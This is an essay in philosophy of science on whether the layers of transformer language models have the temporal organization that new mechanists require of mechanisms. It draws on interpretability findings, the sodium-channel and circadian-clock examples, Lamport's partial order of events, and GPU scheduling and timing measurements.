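# Temporal organization in mechanisms and the depth of neural networks

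## What the question asks about mechanisms, layers and tokens

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and returns a probability for every fragment that might come next. It computes in layers, applied one after another, and produces an answer one fragment at a time. The new mechanists, a group of philosophers of science, hold that explaining a phenomenon means showing how organized parts bring it about, and they count the timing of the parts' activities as part of that organization. The question is whether a network's layers have this kind of temporal organization or some weaker kind of order.

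Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same two steps inside the network using attribution graphs, a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) had tried out on an 18-layer model. The method replaces part of the network with a more readable substitute, whose units ("features") often correspond to a recognizable concept, and then maps which features promote which others. In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" promotes the output "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips Texas.

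Since the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the original network. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". These results are good evidence for a real intermediate step, but only for this prompt. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In building their graphs, they also took as given the attention patterns that route information from word to word.

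All of this happens in a single forward pass (one computation of the network's output from its input), before the model has produced any word of the answer. It is natural to say that the model *first* finds the state and *then* the capital. Suppose, for illustration, that the Texas features arise in layer 3 and the Austin features in layer 20. Layer 3 comes before layer 20 in some sense, and if the model goes on to write ten words about Austin, the first word comes before the tenth in some sense. It is not obvious that the two senses are the same.

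### Mechanistic explanation and trained networks

A mechanistic explanation starts from a phenomenon, such as the completion "Austin", and identifies the parts responsible for it, their activities, and the organization that makes them jointly responsible. Shuffling the gears of a clock stops it from telling the time because the clock depends on how its parts are organized, whereas the weight of a heap of sand stays the same however its grains are arranged. Organization includes where the parts are and which act on which. It also includes the order, rate and duration of their activities, which together make up the mechanism's temporal organization.

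Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that explanations of this kind are now wanted in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks perform their computations. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write out an entire language model as a composite function, with every transformation in every layer, and still not explain why it behaves as it does in a given context. An explanation also needs the causal structure, which researchers have to find by changing something inside the network and observing the effect, as in the Dallas experiment. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the philosophers' scheme, including its set-up and termination conditions, to an image classifier.

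Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) tie explanation to layers most closely, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. On their account, two algorithms that give the same outputs may still differ in how well they explain a network. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's values at each layer, so that "the stages of the explanation should match the model layers". They also ask for a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps.

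That standard treats layers as the natural places to divide a network. Williams and colleagues are more doubtful about natural divisions in general, because neurons, parameters and attention heads often do not correspond to any meaningful role, and there may be no single correct way to divide a network. Networks are built in layers, but that does not settle whether explanations of them should also be divided by layer.

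### What a layer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the description of them that most interpretability researchers now use. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The layers then update the vector at each token position:

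$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, and $f_l$ is whatever that layer computes from it. The layer does not replace the vector. It adds something to it. Written out over $L$ layers, the last vector is

$$x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_{L-1}(x_{L-1}),$$

the embedding plus the output of every layer. The running vector is the *residual stream*. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and layers "read" from it and "write" to it (their words for a linear map in and a linear map out).

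A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so layer 20 can use what layer 3 added without layers 4 to 19 having to pass it along. The order of the layers shows in the arguments of the functions, not in the plus signs, since the terms of a sum can be added in any order. Layer 3 comes before layer 20 in the minimal sense that layer 20's input contains layer 3's output, while layer 3's input never contains layer 20's output.

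The number of layers applied in this way is the network's depth. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. What counts as one layer is partly a convention. Here, as usual, it means a block made up of an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) describes a difference in how models arrange the two. In OpenAI's older GPT-2, the MLP works on the stream after attention has added its part, whereas in the Pythia family of research models the two run in parallel. A single layer may therefore contain either two successive steps or one.

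Some newer models also drop the plain addition. With Attention Residuals, the input to layer $l$ is a weighted sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs, which *Depth Memory* (2026) writes as

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and add up to one. Under the older rule every earlier output has a fixed coefficient of one. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses the weighted version according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), and so does the 80-billion-parameter model that *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) documents, with the layers grouped into blocks to save memory. The sum still stops at $l-1$, though. A layer in these models can weigh its predecessors differently, but it has no access to its successors.

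### From one token to the next

The MLP works within a single token position, and attention moves information between positions. At position $t$, an attention head (one of several that run in parallel in each layer) compares a *query* vector computed at $t$ with a *key* vector at each position $s$ it may use. The comparison gives a weight $A_{t,s}$, and the head then forms a weighted sum of *value* vectors:

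$$r_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

The condition $s \le t$ is the causal mask. It gives every later position a weight of zero, so each position attends only to itself and the positions before it. In the worked example in *Transformers*, a set of lecture slides (Wollowski, 2025), the third token is compared only with itself and the first two tokens. In the Dallas prompt, the last position starts with only the token "is", so any information about Dallas has to reach it through attention.

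Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, treat "causal" as another name for left-to-right or autoregressive modelling. The term can be confusing here because it refers to a direction in the text, not to causes in the sense that philosophers of mechanism care about.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure outside the network then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw according to the probabilities (sampling). The software appends the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the network alone a language *model* and the network plus the loop around it a language model *system*. Mechanistic interpretability, as they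 define it, explains only the model. Between the first word of an answer and the tenth, the system therefore repeatedly performs a step that lies outside the network.

Because of the causal mask, a new token cannot change anything the network computed at earlier positions, so the keys and values from those positions stay valid. Software stores them, layer by layer, in the *key-value cache*, which avoids a great deal of repeated computation. For each new token, the network computes only one new position through all its layers, and at each layer it compares the new query with the stored keys. The cache does not change the mathematical function. In practice, this gives inference two phases, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes as prefill, in which the network processes the whole prompt in parallel, and decoding, in which it generates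 the response one token at a time.

The computation at a position can concern words beyond the next one. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and the alternative "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Steering those features at the line break changed the line's last word, while steering them at other positions had no effect. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan ahead, or their tools may have failed to detect it.

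### Three orders

With both indices in place, the update at layer $l$ and position $t$ is

$$x_{l+1,t} = x_{l,t} + f_l(x_{l,1}, \dots, x_{l,t}).$$

*Layer order* is the order of the index $l$. The architecture fixes this order, which restarts from zero at every position. *Token order* is the order of $t$, which is the order of the text. *Clock time* is when a particular machine carries out each part of the computation and how long that part takes. The formula does not include clock time.

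"Sequence" can mean any of these, and they can easily give different orders. During prefill, the network may compute layer 3 for all ten words of a prompt at once, so the first word comes before the tenth in the text but its layer 3 computation does not happen earlier. During ordinary decoding, layer 20 at the first generated word runs before layer 3 at the second, because the second word does not exist until the whole stack has run on the first. A faster chip shortens every step without changing $l$ or $t$, and the same computation can be scheduled in more than one way.

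Research comparing language models with the brain also has to distinguish token position from depth. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) treats them separately. A model updates a layered state with each token, as a reader updates an internal state with each word, and the content of the model's state also varies with depth. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as* (2025) compares depth directly with time. For each of nine layers of Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, the study finds the time after word onset at which the layer best matches recorded brain activity. It then scores how closely the order of the layers follows the order of those times. A high score would show that the two orders agree, but not that the layers have durations of their own.

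### Layers as stages

Interpretability researchers often call groups of layers "stages". Lad and colleagues hypothesize four, which they suspect are universal in language models. In the first, *detokenization*, early layers merge the pieces of a word or name into one unit. *Feature engineering* then builds up information about the context, *prediction ensembling* turns it into candidate next tokens, and *residual sharpening* removes what would make the final choice less clear. They warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that more than one stage can occur at the same time. Later papers have adopted these terms. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) treats detokenization as the first stage of inference, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) locates it in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers across twelve models. The cryptography paper instead uses "stages"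 for prefill and decoding, which follow one another in time.

For new mechanists, a mechanism has stages that lead from a beginning to an end. Each stage brings about the next, and the stages have an order, a rate and a duration. The layers of a neural network plainly have an order. The first question is whether they are stages in this full sense, or whether their order is only one of dependence, which leaves open when anything happens and how long it takes. Language models also generate one token after another, so the second question is how the order of the layers relates to the order of the text, and which of the two, if either, is the temporal organization of the mechanism.

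The answer affects how much a finding about layers explains. The evidence may be too weak to support a process explanation, even though people will assume they have one when they hear that a network detokenizes, then builds features, then predicts. Often the evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from the activations at a given depth. Millière and Buckner stress that a successful probe shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. The answer also matters in practice, because an intermediate step in token order is text that anyone can read, whereas the step through Texas occurred in layer order and left no trace in the model's answer.

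## What new mechanists mean by temporal organization

New mechanists take their idea of a stage mostly from biology. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they are "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or ...", and later authors keep returning to this definition. Entities are the parts, such as a neuron or a protein. Activities are what the parts do, such as binding, rotating or diffusing, and they produce change. When one neuron signals to another, it releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap between the cells, bind to receptors on the second cell and so change its voltage.

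Machamer and colleagues write that entities often need the right location, structure and orientation, and that their activities "must have a temporal order, rate, and duration". They immediately illustrate the spatial requirement (two neurons have to be close together for diffusion to work) but not the temporal one, so readers have to infer its meaning from their worked example. They limit their analysis to molecular biology and neurobiology; they suspect it might extend to cognitive mechanisms but leave that open.

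### The sodium channel

The example is the sodium channel, a protein that lets sodium into a neuron. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Depolarization is a shift of this voltage in the positive direction. It happens when sodium channels in the membrane open and positively charged sodium ions flow in.

The description begins with *set-up conditions*. A wave of depolarization is already spreading along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, and the concentration of sodium differs between the inside and outside of the cell. The channel protein has a corkscrew-shaped stretch, the voltage gate, which carries evenly spaced positive charges. It also has a hairpin turn, the pore lining, with its own pattern of charges. Temperature, acidity and whether certain drugs are present also matter. These conditions may all result from earlier processes,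 but scientists usually treat them as a static starting point.

The *intermediate activities* come next. The spreading depolarization repels the positive charges in the voltage gate. The gate rotates and opens a pore through the membrane. The protein's change in shape moves the hairpins into the pore, where their charges make the pore selective for sodium. Sodium ions then move through the pore into the cell.

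The *termination condition* is a higher concentration of sodium inside the cell, with the corresponding rise in voltage. Machamer and colleagues call such an endpoint "privileged", which it can be because it is the product that scientists set out to understand, an equilibrium, or the final stage of what they regard as a single process. Here researchers count the depolarization of the axon terminal as one process, which ends once the sodium has entered.

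Some of this structure depends on how researchers describe the channel. The endpoint they choose is an early stage of a larger process, in which the neuron goes on to release neurotransmitter. They also divide the activities into stages for convenience, but Machamer and colleagues think it more accurate to view them as continuous processes, because the repulsion grows and the helix turns further as the depolarization spreads. The stages need not form a single line either, since a mechanism may contain forks, joins or cycles. The order of the activities, however, is a fact about the channel, because the pore must open before sodium can enter, however researchers divide the process.

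The example gives voltages and an order of events, but no figure for how fast the helix turns or how long the pore stays open. Rate and duration play no apparent role in it, even though they are part of the requirement it is meant to illustrate.

### Why they avoid "input" and "output"

Machamer and colleagues prefer "set-up conditions" and "termination conditions" to "inputs" and "outputs" because most of the set-up never enters the mechanism from outside. The shape of the channel, for example, is part of the mechanism, and predicting what happens next requires knowing it. On this usage, a language model's trained weights would belong to the set-up along with the prompt. "Output" is also misleading because it implies that something comes out, even though the mechanism in this case takes something in.

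Their choice of words also reflects a view about explanation. A table of inputs and outputs can be accurate and still explain nothing. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver 2006) gives the examples of a rooster crowing before dawn and a barometer falling before a storm. The events reliably occur in that order, but neither pair contains an activity by which the earlier event brings about the later one.

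Craver, one of the three people who had objected to the words "input" and "output", now uses them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015, revised 2024) includes a picture of a mechanism as a process extended in time between inputs and outputs, adapted from a 2021 picture by Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich. The newer picture shows parts and activities between the input and the output, so the earlier objection was probably to leaving these out.

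### Productive continuity

Machamer and colleagues write a simple mechanism as A→B→C. Each arrow stands for an activity by which one stage brings about the next, and these activities give the mechanism its *productive continuity*. If nobody can say what an activity is, the explanation has a gap. A complete description runs from set-up to termination without gaps, and they call one with gaps a mechanism sketch, which is useful mainly for showing where more work is needed.

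Their historical case is the synthesis of proteins, which are chains of amino acids in a definite order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed the source of the energy and the place where the chain forms, but it contained no activity that could put the amino acids in order. In 1954 James Watson filled this gap by proposing that RNA had holes of different shapes and that each amino acid dropped into the hole that fitted it. His account was continuous and intelligible, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and biologists found that ribosomal RNA is very similar in species whose DNA is very different, so holes in it could hardly account for the different proteins. In the account that replaced Watson's, messenger RNA carries the order, and transfer RNAs deliver the amino acids by pairing with it through hydrogen bonds.

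Machamer and colleagues accept that an explanation can make a phenomenon intelligible without being correct, so the absence of gaps in an explanation is not evidence that it is true. What counts as a gap also depends on the field, because explanations "bottom out" in activities that the field regards as unproblematic. A molecular biologist, for example, does not normally go on from hydrogen bonding to quantum mechanics.

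Gaps can also hide behind verbs. Craver lists "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent" as *filler terms*, words that often indicate some activity without saying which. They do no harm as acknowledged placeholders. The trouble starts when people forget that they are placeholders and believe they understand something. ("Promotes", the verb for the links in the Dallas attribution graph, invites the same question.)

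Craver borrows a criterion from James Woodward and Judea Pearl to tell real arrows from spurious ones. If an activity connects X to Y, it should be possible to change Y by intervening on X. Changing the voltage across the membrane changes how easily sodium passes through the channels, so that arrow meets the criterion. An arrow from a rooster's brain to the sunrise does not, because interfering with the brain cannot make the sun rise.

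Philosophers dispute whether passing such tests is enough. Machamer and Craver both helped write the original definition, but according to the original 2015 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Machamer came to hold that causation consists in productive activities, while Craver moved towards the counterfactual view. On that view, C causes E if an ideal intervention on C would change E, whether or not anything physically connects the two. The counterfactual view has a clear advantage in biology, where mechanisms often work by removing an obstacle, with no continuous process running from cause to effect. It is also a weaker requirement, because even when a chain of dependences passes every intervention test, a defender of activities can still ask what each link consists in. "Productive continuity" can therefore mean that a productive activity connects each stage to the next, or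 only that each stage depends counterfactually on the one before.

### Tests for organization

Craver's tests for organization go back to William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology who contrasted organized wholes with aggregates. Swapping an aggregate's parts, or taking it apart and reassembling it, doesn't change the property of interest, and adding or removing parts changes that property only in proportion. According to Craver, interchanging a mechanism's parts indiscriminately disturbs the behaviour of the whole, and adding or removing parts typically causes discontinuities in that behaviour.

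Craver calls the results of these tests *symptoms*, a fitting word because a disturbance indicates that the arrangement matters but not whether it is spatial, temporal or hierarchical. The clock with shuffled gears probably stops because the gears no longer mesh, which doesn't show how fast any of them has to turn. A missing disturbance is just as easy to misread, because "indiscriminately" and "typically" allow for mechanisms with some interchangeable parts. Exchanging one sodium channel for an identical neighbour, for example, would presumably change nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2015 text describes a spectrum from pure aggregates to highly organized mechanisms, with many biological mechanisms containing parts from all along it. Experiments that swap or delete a transformer's layers are tests of this kind and require the same caution.

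Deleting a component can also show whether it is relevant at all. Researchers can inactivate the sodium channels with a drug and watch what happens to the rising phase of the action potential, the brief spike of voltage that travels along an axon. Craver pairs this with the converse experiment, in which researchers inject current into the whole cell and watch the channels respond. Done properly, the two experiments show that part and whole depend on each other, but not when the part has to act or for how long.

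Craver's discussion of the action potential itself is better evidence about timing. The explanation includes when the various channels open, how long they stay open and when they shut off, so rate and duration matter here in a way they did not in the example from 2000. They matter because an action potential has a characteristic shape in time, and changing the channels' timing would change the shape that needs explaining. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations in 1952 from which one can derive this shape. They still insisted that they had not explained it, because they did not know what made the membrane's conductance change when it did, and Craver thinks they were right.

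This leaves two ways to read the requirement that activities have an order, rate and duration. On the weaker reading, activities only need to have these features, which excludes nothing physical because every physical activity takes some time and proceeds at some speed. On the more demanding reading, timing belongs to a mechanism's organization only if different timing would change the phenomenon. Craver's practice fits the demanding reading, because he says that a mechanistic explanation shows how features of the phenomenon depend on features of the mechanism's organization. Machamer and colleagues' wording in 2000 fits either reading, although they count rate and duration among the things that distinguish one activity from another.

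They also write that a biologist can relate the order of DNA bases to the order of amino acids with an algorithm, which represents the mechanism of protein synthesis in abstract form. Once someone writes the algorithm in a programming language and runs it on hardware, it becomes an actual mechanism, but "of a very different kind". We can therefore ask about either the abstract description or the running machine, but only the running machine has a rate.

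### Clocks that nobody starts

William Bechtel, who wrote one of the founding books of the new mechanism with Robert Richardson in 1993, objects to the start-to-finish picture. It suits sequential systems, in which each operation passes its product to the next, as on an assembly line, and reactive systems, which start only when something sets them off. Bechtel points out that biologists increasingly find mechanisms whose later operations feed back on earlier ones and which are active without any stimulus.

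His main example is the circadian clock, which keeps roughly 24-hour time in organisms from bacteria to humans. Light adjusts the clock, but it keeps running in constant conditions, with a period close to 24 hours. In 1990 Paul Hardin and colleagues proposed a mechanism for the clock in fruit flies. The cell transcribes a gene called *period* into messenger RNA, the RNA leaves the nucleus, and the cell uses it to make a protein, PER. PER enters the nucleus and inhibits the transcription of its own gene. As PER breaks down, it inhibits transcription less, and transcription increases again. RNA levels peak several hours before protein levels do.

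Following the arrows round this loop does not reveal whether it will keep cycling or settle at a steady level. Albert Goldbeter took up that question in 1995 with a model of five differential equations. The first gives the rate of change of the RNA concentration $M$:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = v_s\,\frac{K_I^n}{K_I^n + P_N^n} - v_m\,\frac{M}{K_m + M}$$

Here $P_N$ is the concentration of PER in the nucleus. The first term is the rate of production, which can never exceed $v_s$ and falls as $P_N$ rises past the threshold $K_I$, more sharply for larger $n$. The second term is the rate of breakdown, which has a maximum of $v_m$, and the constant $K_m$ sets how much RNA it takes to approach that maximum. With biologically plausible values, the model oscillated indefinitely and returned to the same cycle after a disturbance. With other values, a loop of this kind may instead settle into a steady state.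 Two loops with the same parts, activities and arrows can therefore differ in whether they oscillate, partly because their rates differ.

The central clock in mammals is a small region of the hypothalamus with thousands of neurons. When researchers separated these neurons in a dish, individual cells kept periods from about 21 to 26 hours. The daily rhythm of a whole animal is far steadier because signals synchronize the cells. The rhythm therefore depends on the phase of one cell's cycle relative to another's, which "order, rate, and duration" does not obviously cover.

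The objection shows that the definition of 2000 is wrong to require a start and a finish of every mechanism, but it does not affect the rest of temporal organization. Machamer and colleagues allow cycles, and their list of possible endpoints includes "a repressed or activated state", so they could describe one cycle of the clock by treating the beginning of transcription as the set-up and its suppression as the termination. But the phenomenon is that the cycle keeps repeating, which is not the end state of any one cycle, and nothing in the fly makes transcription a better starting point than, say, the arrival of PER in the nucleus. Rate also matters considerably more in the clock than it did in the sodium channel.

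Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen want what they call *dynamic mechanistic explanation*, which combines parts and operations with the patterns of their change over time. According to the 2015 encyclopedia text, some philosophers think that dynamical models go beyond the mechanistic framework, while others think that such models are either merely descriptive or capture a mechanism's temporal organization. Goldbeter's equation looks like a clear case of capturing temporal organization, since $M$ and $P_N$ are amounts of identified molecules and each term is the rate of an identified operation.

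### Minimal definitions

Later definitions avoid Bechtel's problem by not mentioning a start or finish. In 2012 Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson offered a "consensus concept", on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities and activities organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Glennan's "minimal mechanism" is nearly the same. The original clause was unusual. Of the five definitions from 1996 to 2005 that the revised encyclopedia entry sets out, only that of Machamer and colleagues mentions start and termination conditions.

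The minimal definitions also drop regularity, which allows for mechanisms that work only once, such as the chain of events that a historian might call the mechanism behind the First World War. They do not mention time, so any temporal requirement has to come from the word "organized", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such terms "can be made concrete in lax or demanding ways". Something can therefore easily qualify as a minimal mechanism even when its temporal organization has not been examined.

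"Responsible for" is just as elastic. The 2015 text distinguishes three relations that a mechanism can have to its phenomenon:

- A mechanism *produces* a phenomenon when a causal sequence ends in it, as when a virus produces symptoms or a cell makes a protein.
- A mechanism *underlies* a phenomenon when the phenomenon is a capacity or behaviour of the whole, as with working memory.
- A mechanism *maintains* a phenomenon when it holds a state of affairs in place, as when the body keeps its temperature within narrow limits.

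Only production has a built-in end. Temperature control has no final stage, and a capacity such as working memory is not an event at the end of a chain. One can often translate between these ways of talking if it is clear what the phenomenon is. Even Darden and Craver, who co-wrote a definition of mechanism, do not always agree on that. Darden often identifies the phenomenon with the end state (the finished protein), and Craver with what the mechanism as a whole can do. When a language model answers "Austin", the phenomenon could likewise be one token at the end of a computation or a general capacity to name state capitals.

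### The separable conditions

"Temporal organization" thus covers several conditions, and a system can meet some without the others. Crowing comes before dawn, but there is no productive continuity between them. A diagram from DNA through RNA to protein gives an order and names the activities, but gives no rates. The fly's clock has order, rates and durations, but no privileged start or end. The conditions, and who requires them, are as follows.

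- Order: some activities come before others. Machamer and colleagues require it, while allowing forks, joins and cycles. Craver includes it in the arrangement that his tests probe. Bechtel keeps it in a local form, since round a loop each step has a predecessor but none is first.
- Rate: the activities proceed at particular speeds. Machamer and colleagues require it in name. Bechtel makes it essential wherever feedback decides what the whole will do.
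- Duration: the activities last for particular lengths of time. Machamer and colleagues require it, and Craver shows it at work in the action potential.
- Productive continuity: each stage brings about the next, with no gaps. Machamer and colleagues require it of complete descriptions. Craver does too, and spells out the links partly in terms of what an intervention would change.
- A privileged start: a set-up that counts as the beginning. Among these authors, only Machamer and colleagues build it into the definition, and they admit that it is an idealization. Bechtel denies that every mechanism has one.
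- A privileged end: a state that counts as the finish. The division is the same as for the start. Illari and Williamson, like Glennan in his minimal definition, name none of the six conditions and ask only for organization.

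## Dependency order and clock time in a forward pass

The formula for a forward pass gives only a partial order for its computations, and no rates or durations. This order is easiest to see in a *computation graph*, where each node is one computation and an arrow runs from node a to node b if b uses the result of a. The arrows cannot form a loop, because a computation that needed its own result could never start.

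If the arrows lead from a to b, directly or through other nodes, a has to come before b. This relation is the *dependency order*. It is a partial order, so it leaves two computations unordered if no path leads between them in either direction. Either can then run first, or both can run at once.

Neural network software works directly from such graphs. *TensorFlow* (2016) describes how Google's system keeps a count, for each node, of the dependencies that have not yet run. When the count reaches zero, the node joins a queue of ready nodes, which the system processes in "some unspecified order". Any order works because every node in the queue already has its inputs.

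### Lamport's "happened before"

Computer scientists met the same kind of order earlier, in networks of computers that have no common clock. Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, published in 1978, points out that most people would say a happened before b if a happened at an earlier time. But each computer has its own clock, and no clock is perfectly accurate. He therefore defines "happened before" without clocks, as the smallest relation that satisfies three rules:

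- If a and b are events in the same process (a sequence of events, such as one running program) and a comes earlier in it, then a happened before b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a happened before b.
- If a happened before b, and b before c, then a happened before c.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. On Lamport's causal reading, a happened before b if a can affect b, so concurrent events cannot affect each other. We can number all the events so that every pair has an order, but many different numberings respect the three rules, and only the partial order is "uniquely determined by the system of events".

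An arrow in a computation graph plays the same role as a message in Lamport's "happened before" relation, so the dependency order and Lamport's order are very similar. They differ because Lamport's relation also orders any two computations that one processor runs one after the other, even if neither uses the other's result. The relation for an actual run therefore contains the whole dependency order plus extra pairs. Those pairs change if the work is divided differently among processors, so only the dependency order is a property of the network itself.

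### Two layers and three tokens

A network with two layers processing a text of three tokens has six cells, where cell (l, t) is what layer l computes at position t. The layer 1 cells depend only on the embeddings, which are available from the start. Because of the causal mask, a layer 2 cell depends on the layer 1 cells at its own position and earlier ones. So (2, 1) depends only on (1, 1), (2, 2) on (1, 1) and (1, 2), and (2, 3) on all three layer 1 cells.

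The six cells form fifteen pairs, and the dependency order determines which cell comes first in six of them. The other nine pairs are unordered, six within a layer and three across layers. For example, (2, 1) and (1, 3) are unordered because the second layer at the first token uses nothing from the third token, and the first layer uses nothing from the second layer.

Here are three timetables for the same graph:

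| Step | Layer by layer | Token by token | Staggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 2) |
| 3 | | (1, 2) | (2, 2), (1, 3) |
| 4 | | (2, 2) | (2, 3) |
| 5 | | (1, 3) | |
| 6 | | (2, 3) | |

Prefill normally goes layer by layer, so it computes (2, 1) after (1, 3). Decoding goes token by token and computes (2, 1) first. Every cell gets the same inputs either way, so in exact arithmetic it produces the same values.

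Cell (1, 1) runs before cell (2, 1) on every timetable, and the order within each of the other five dependent pairs is also fixed. The order within the remaining nine pairs can vary. The lengths of the steps and of any gaps between them can also vary, and the graph shows neither. If a machine runs one cell at a time, 57 of the 720 possible orders satisfy the dependencies.

This count assumes that all three tokens are known in advance. If the model is writing the text, (1, 2) cannot start until the software has used the result of (2, 1) to choose the second token, and (1, 3) must likewise wait for (2, 2). These two extra arrows reduce the 57 orders to one, the token-by-token order, and lengthen the longest chain of dependent computations.

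The extra arrows pass through the sampling procedure outside the network. Lamport describes a similar case, in which someone enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The system may rank the second request first because it has no record of the call. Likewise, the network's graph alone does not require (2, 1) to precede (1, 2). That order comes from the sampling loop, and it disappears when the same text arrives as a prompt.

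A model can also process a prompt one token at a time. In *ForgeMegakernel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built software that does this in a loop.

### Rounding

Chips round their results, so the values on two machines can differ slightly. The cause is usually a difference in the graph rather than in the timetable. For example, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) are different computations, because the second addition depends on a different intermediate result. If the graph includes every rounded operation, every timetable that respects its dependencies gives identical values. A graph whose nodes are whole layers omits these details, so two programs can match it and still group their sums differently.

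Small differences can change the text. Li and colleagues gave one word problem, about a boy planting flowers, to the model Qwen3-4B on four inference engines (the programs that run a model). They used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, but two engines produced a response of 87 tokens and two produced one of 102, which added units such as "flowers/day" to the equations. All four reached the correct answer, 25. Rounding is the likely cause of the difference, though it doesn't always have a visible effect. Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AutoMegaKernel*, reorganized how a small model runs on a chip and got the same greedy output as the ordinary version, token for token.

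### How chips keep to the order

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many small processors that work at the same time. The hardware itself does not make these processors follow the order that a network's dependencies require. If one starts before its inputs have been computed, it will read whatever numbers are in memory.

The usual safeguard is to divide the forward pass into *kernels*, small programs that each perform one or a few operations, and to start no part of a kernel until every part of the previous one has finished. This imposes far more order than the graph requires. *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) gives attention as an example. Each head could start as soon as its own queries, keys and values are ready, but with kernels it has to wait for those of all the other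 heads.

A *megakernel* runs the whole forward pass as one program. Each processor receives its own list of instructions, and counters in memory replace the boundaries between kernels. An instruction adds one to a counter when it finishes, and another instruction waits until the counters it depends on reach a set value. Spector and colleagues also split the middle of each MLP into four pieces with a counter for each, so that the next operation can start on one piece while other processors are still computing the rest. Whether one operation finishes before the next starts therefore depends on how the network is run.

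Jaber and Jaber wrote a program that checks whether a megakernel schedule is legal. It verifies that the graph has no loops, that every wait can end, that whatever an instruction reads comes from an instruction that must already have finished, and that each processor's list is consistent with the dependency order. In a test with 7,160 deliberately awkward schedules, 6,091 of them unsafe, the checker accepted none of the unsafe ones. It also accepted all 360 schedules for real models. This is a company's test of its own software and not a proof, but the checker's design is still informative because it doesn't require the duration of any instruction.

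One of its rules concerns a counter that several instructions increase. The counter records how many have finished but not which ones. If a later instruction waited for any two out of three, its input would depend on which two finished first, so the speed of the processors would affect the result. The checker rejects such schedules. A network's output is therefore independent of clock time partly because engineers have synchronized the program correctly.

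### How long a forward pass takes

Spector and colleagues timed Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta with 16 layers, as it generated a single text. Their megakernel took under a millisecond per forward pass on Nvidia's H100 chip. On the newer B200 a pass took about 600 microseconds, which they broke down as follows:

- 250 microseconds for storing activations, waiting until other processors could read them, and loading them again
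- 200 microseconds for the arithmetic itself
- 80 microseconds for setup and other overheads
- 40 microseconds for low-level synchronization
- 30 microseconds for waiting for weights to arrive from memory

Only a third of the time was spent on the operations in the formula, and most of the rest was spent moving numbers and making sure they had arrived.

Larger models take longer per token. On an H100, Li and colleagues measured about 5.6 milliseconds per token for Qwen3-8B and 9.5 for Llama-2-13B-chat with their megakernels, compared with 6.0 and 9.8 with the inference engine SGLang. The flower problem took between 3.8 and 4.8 milliseconds per token, depending on the engine. The megakernels were faster than SGLang in all 13 configurations, while accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems differed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

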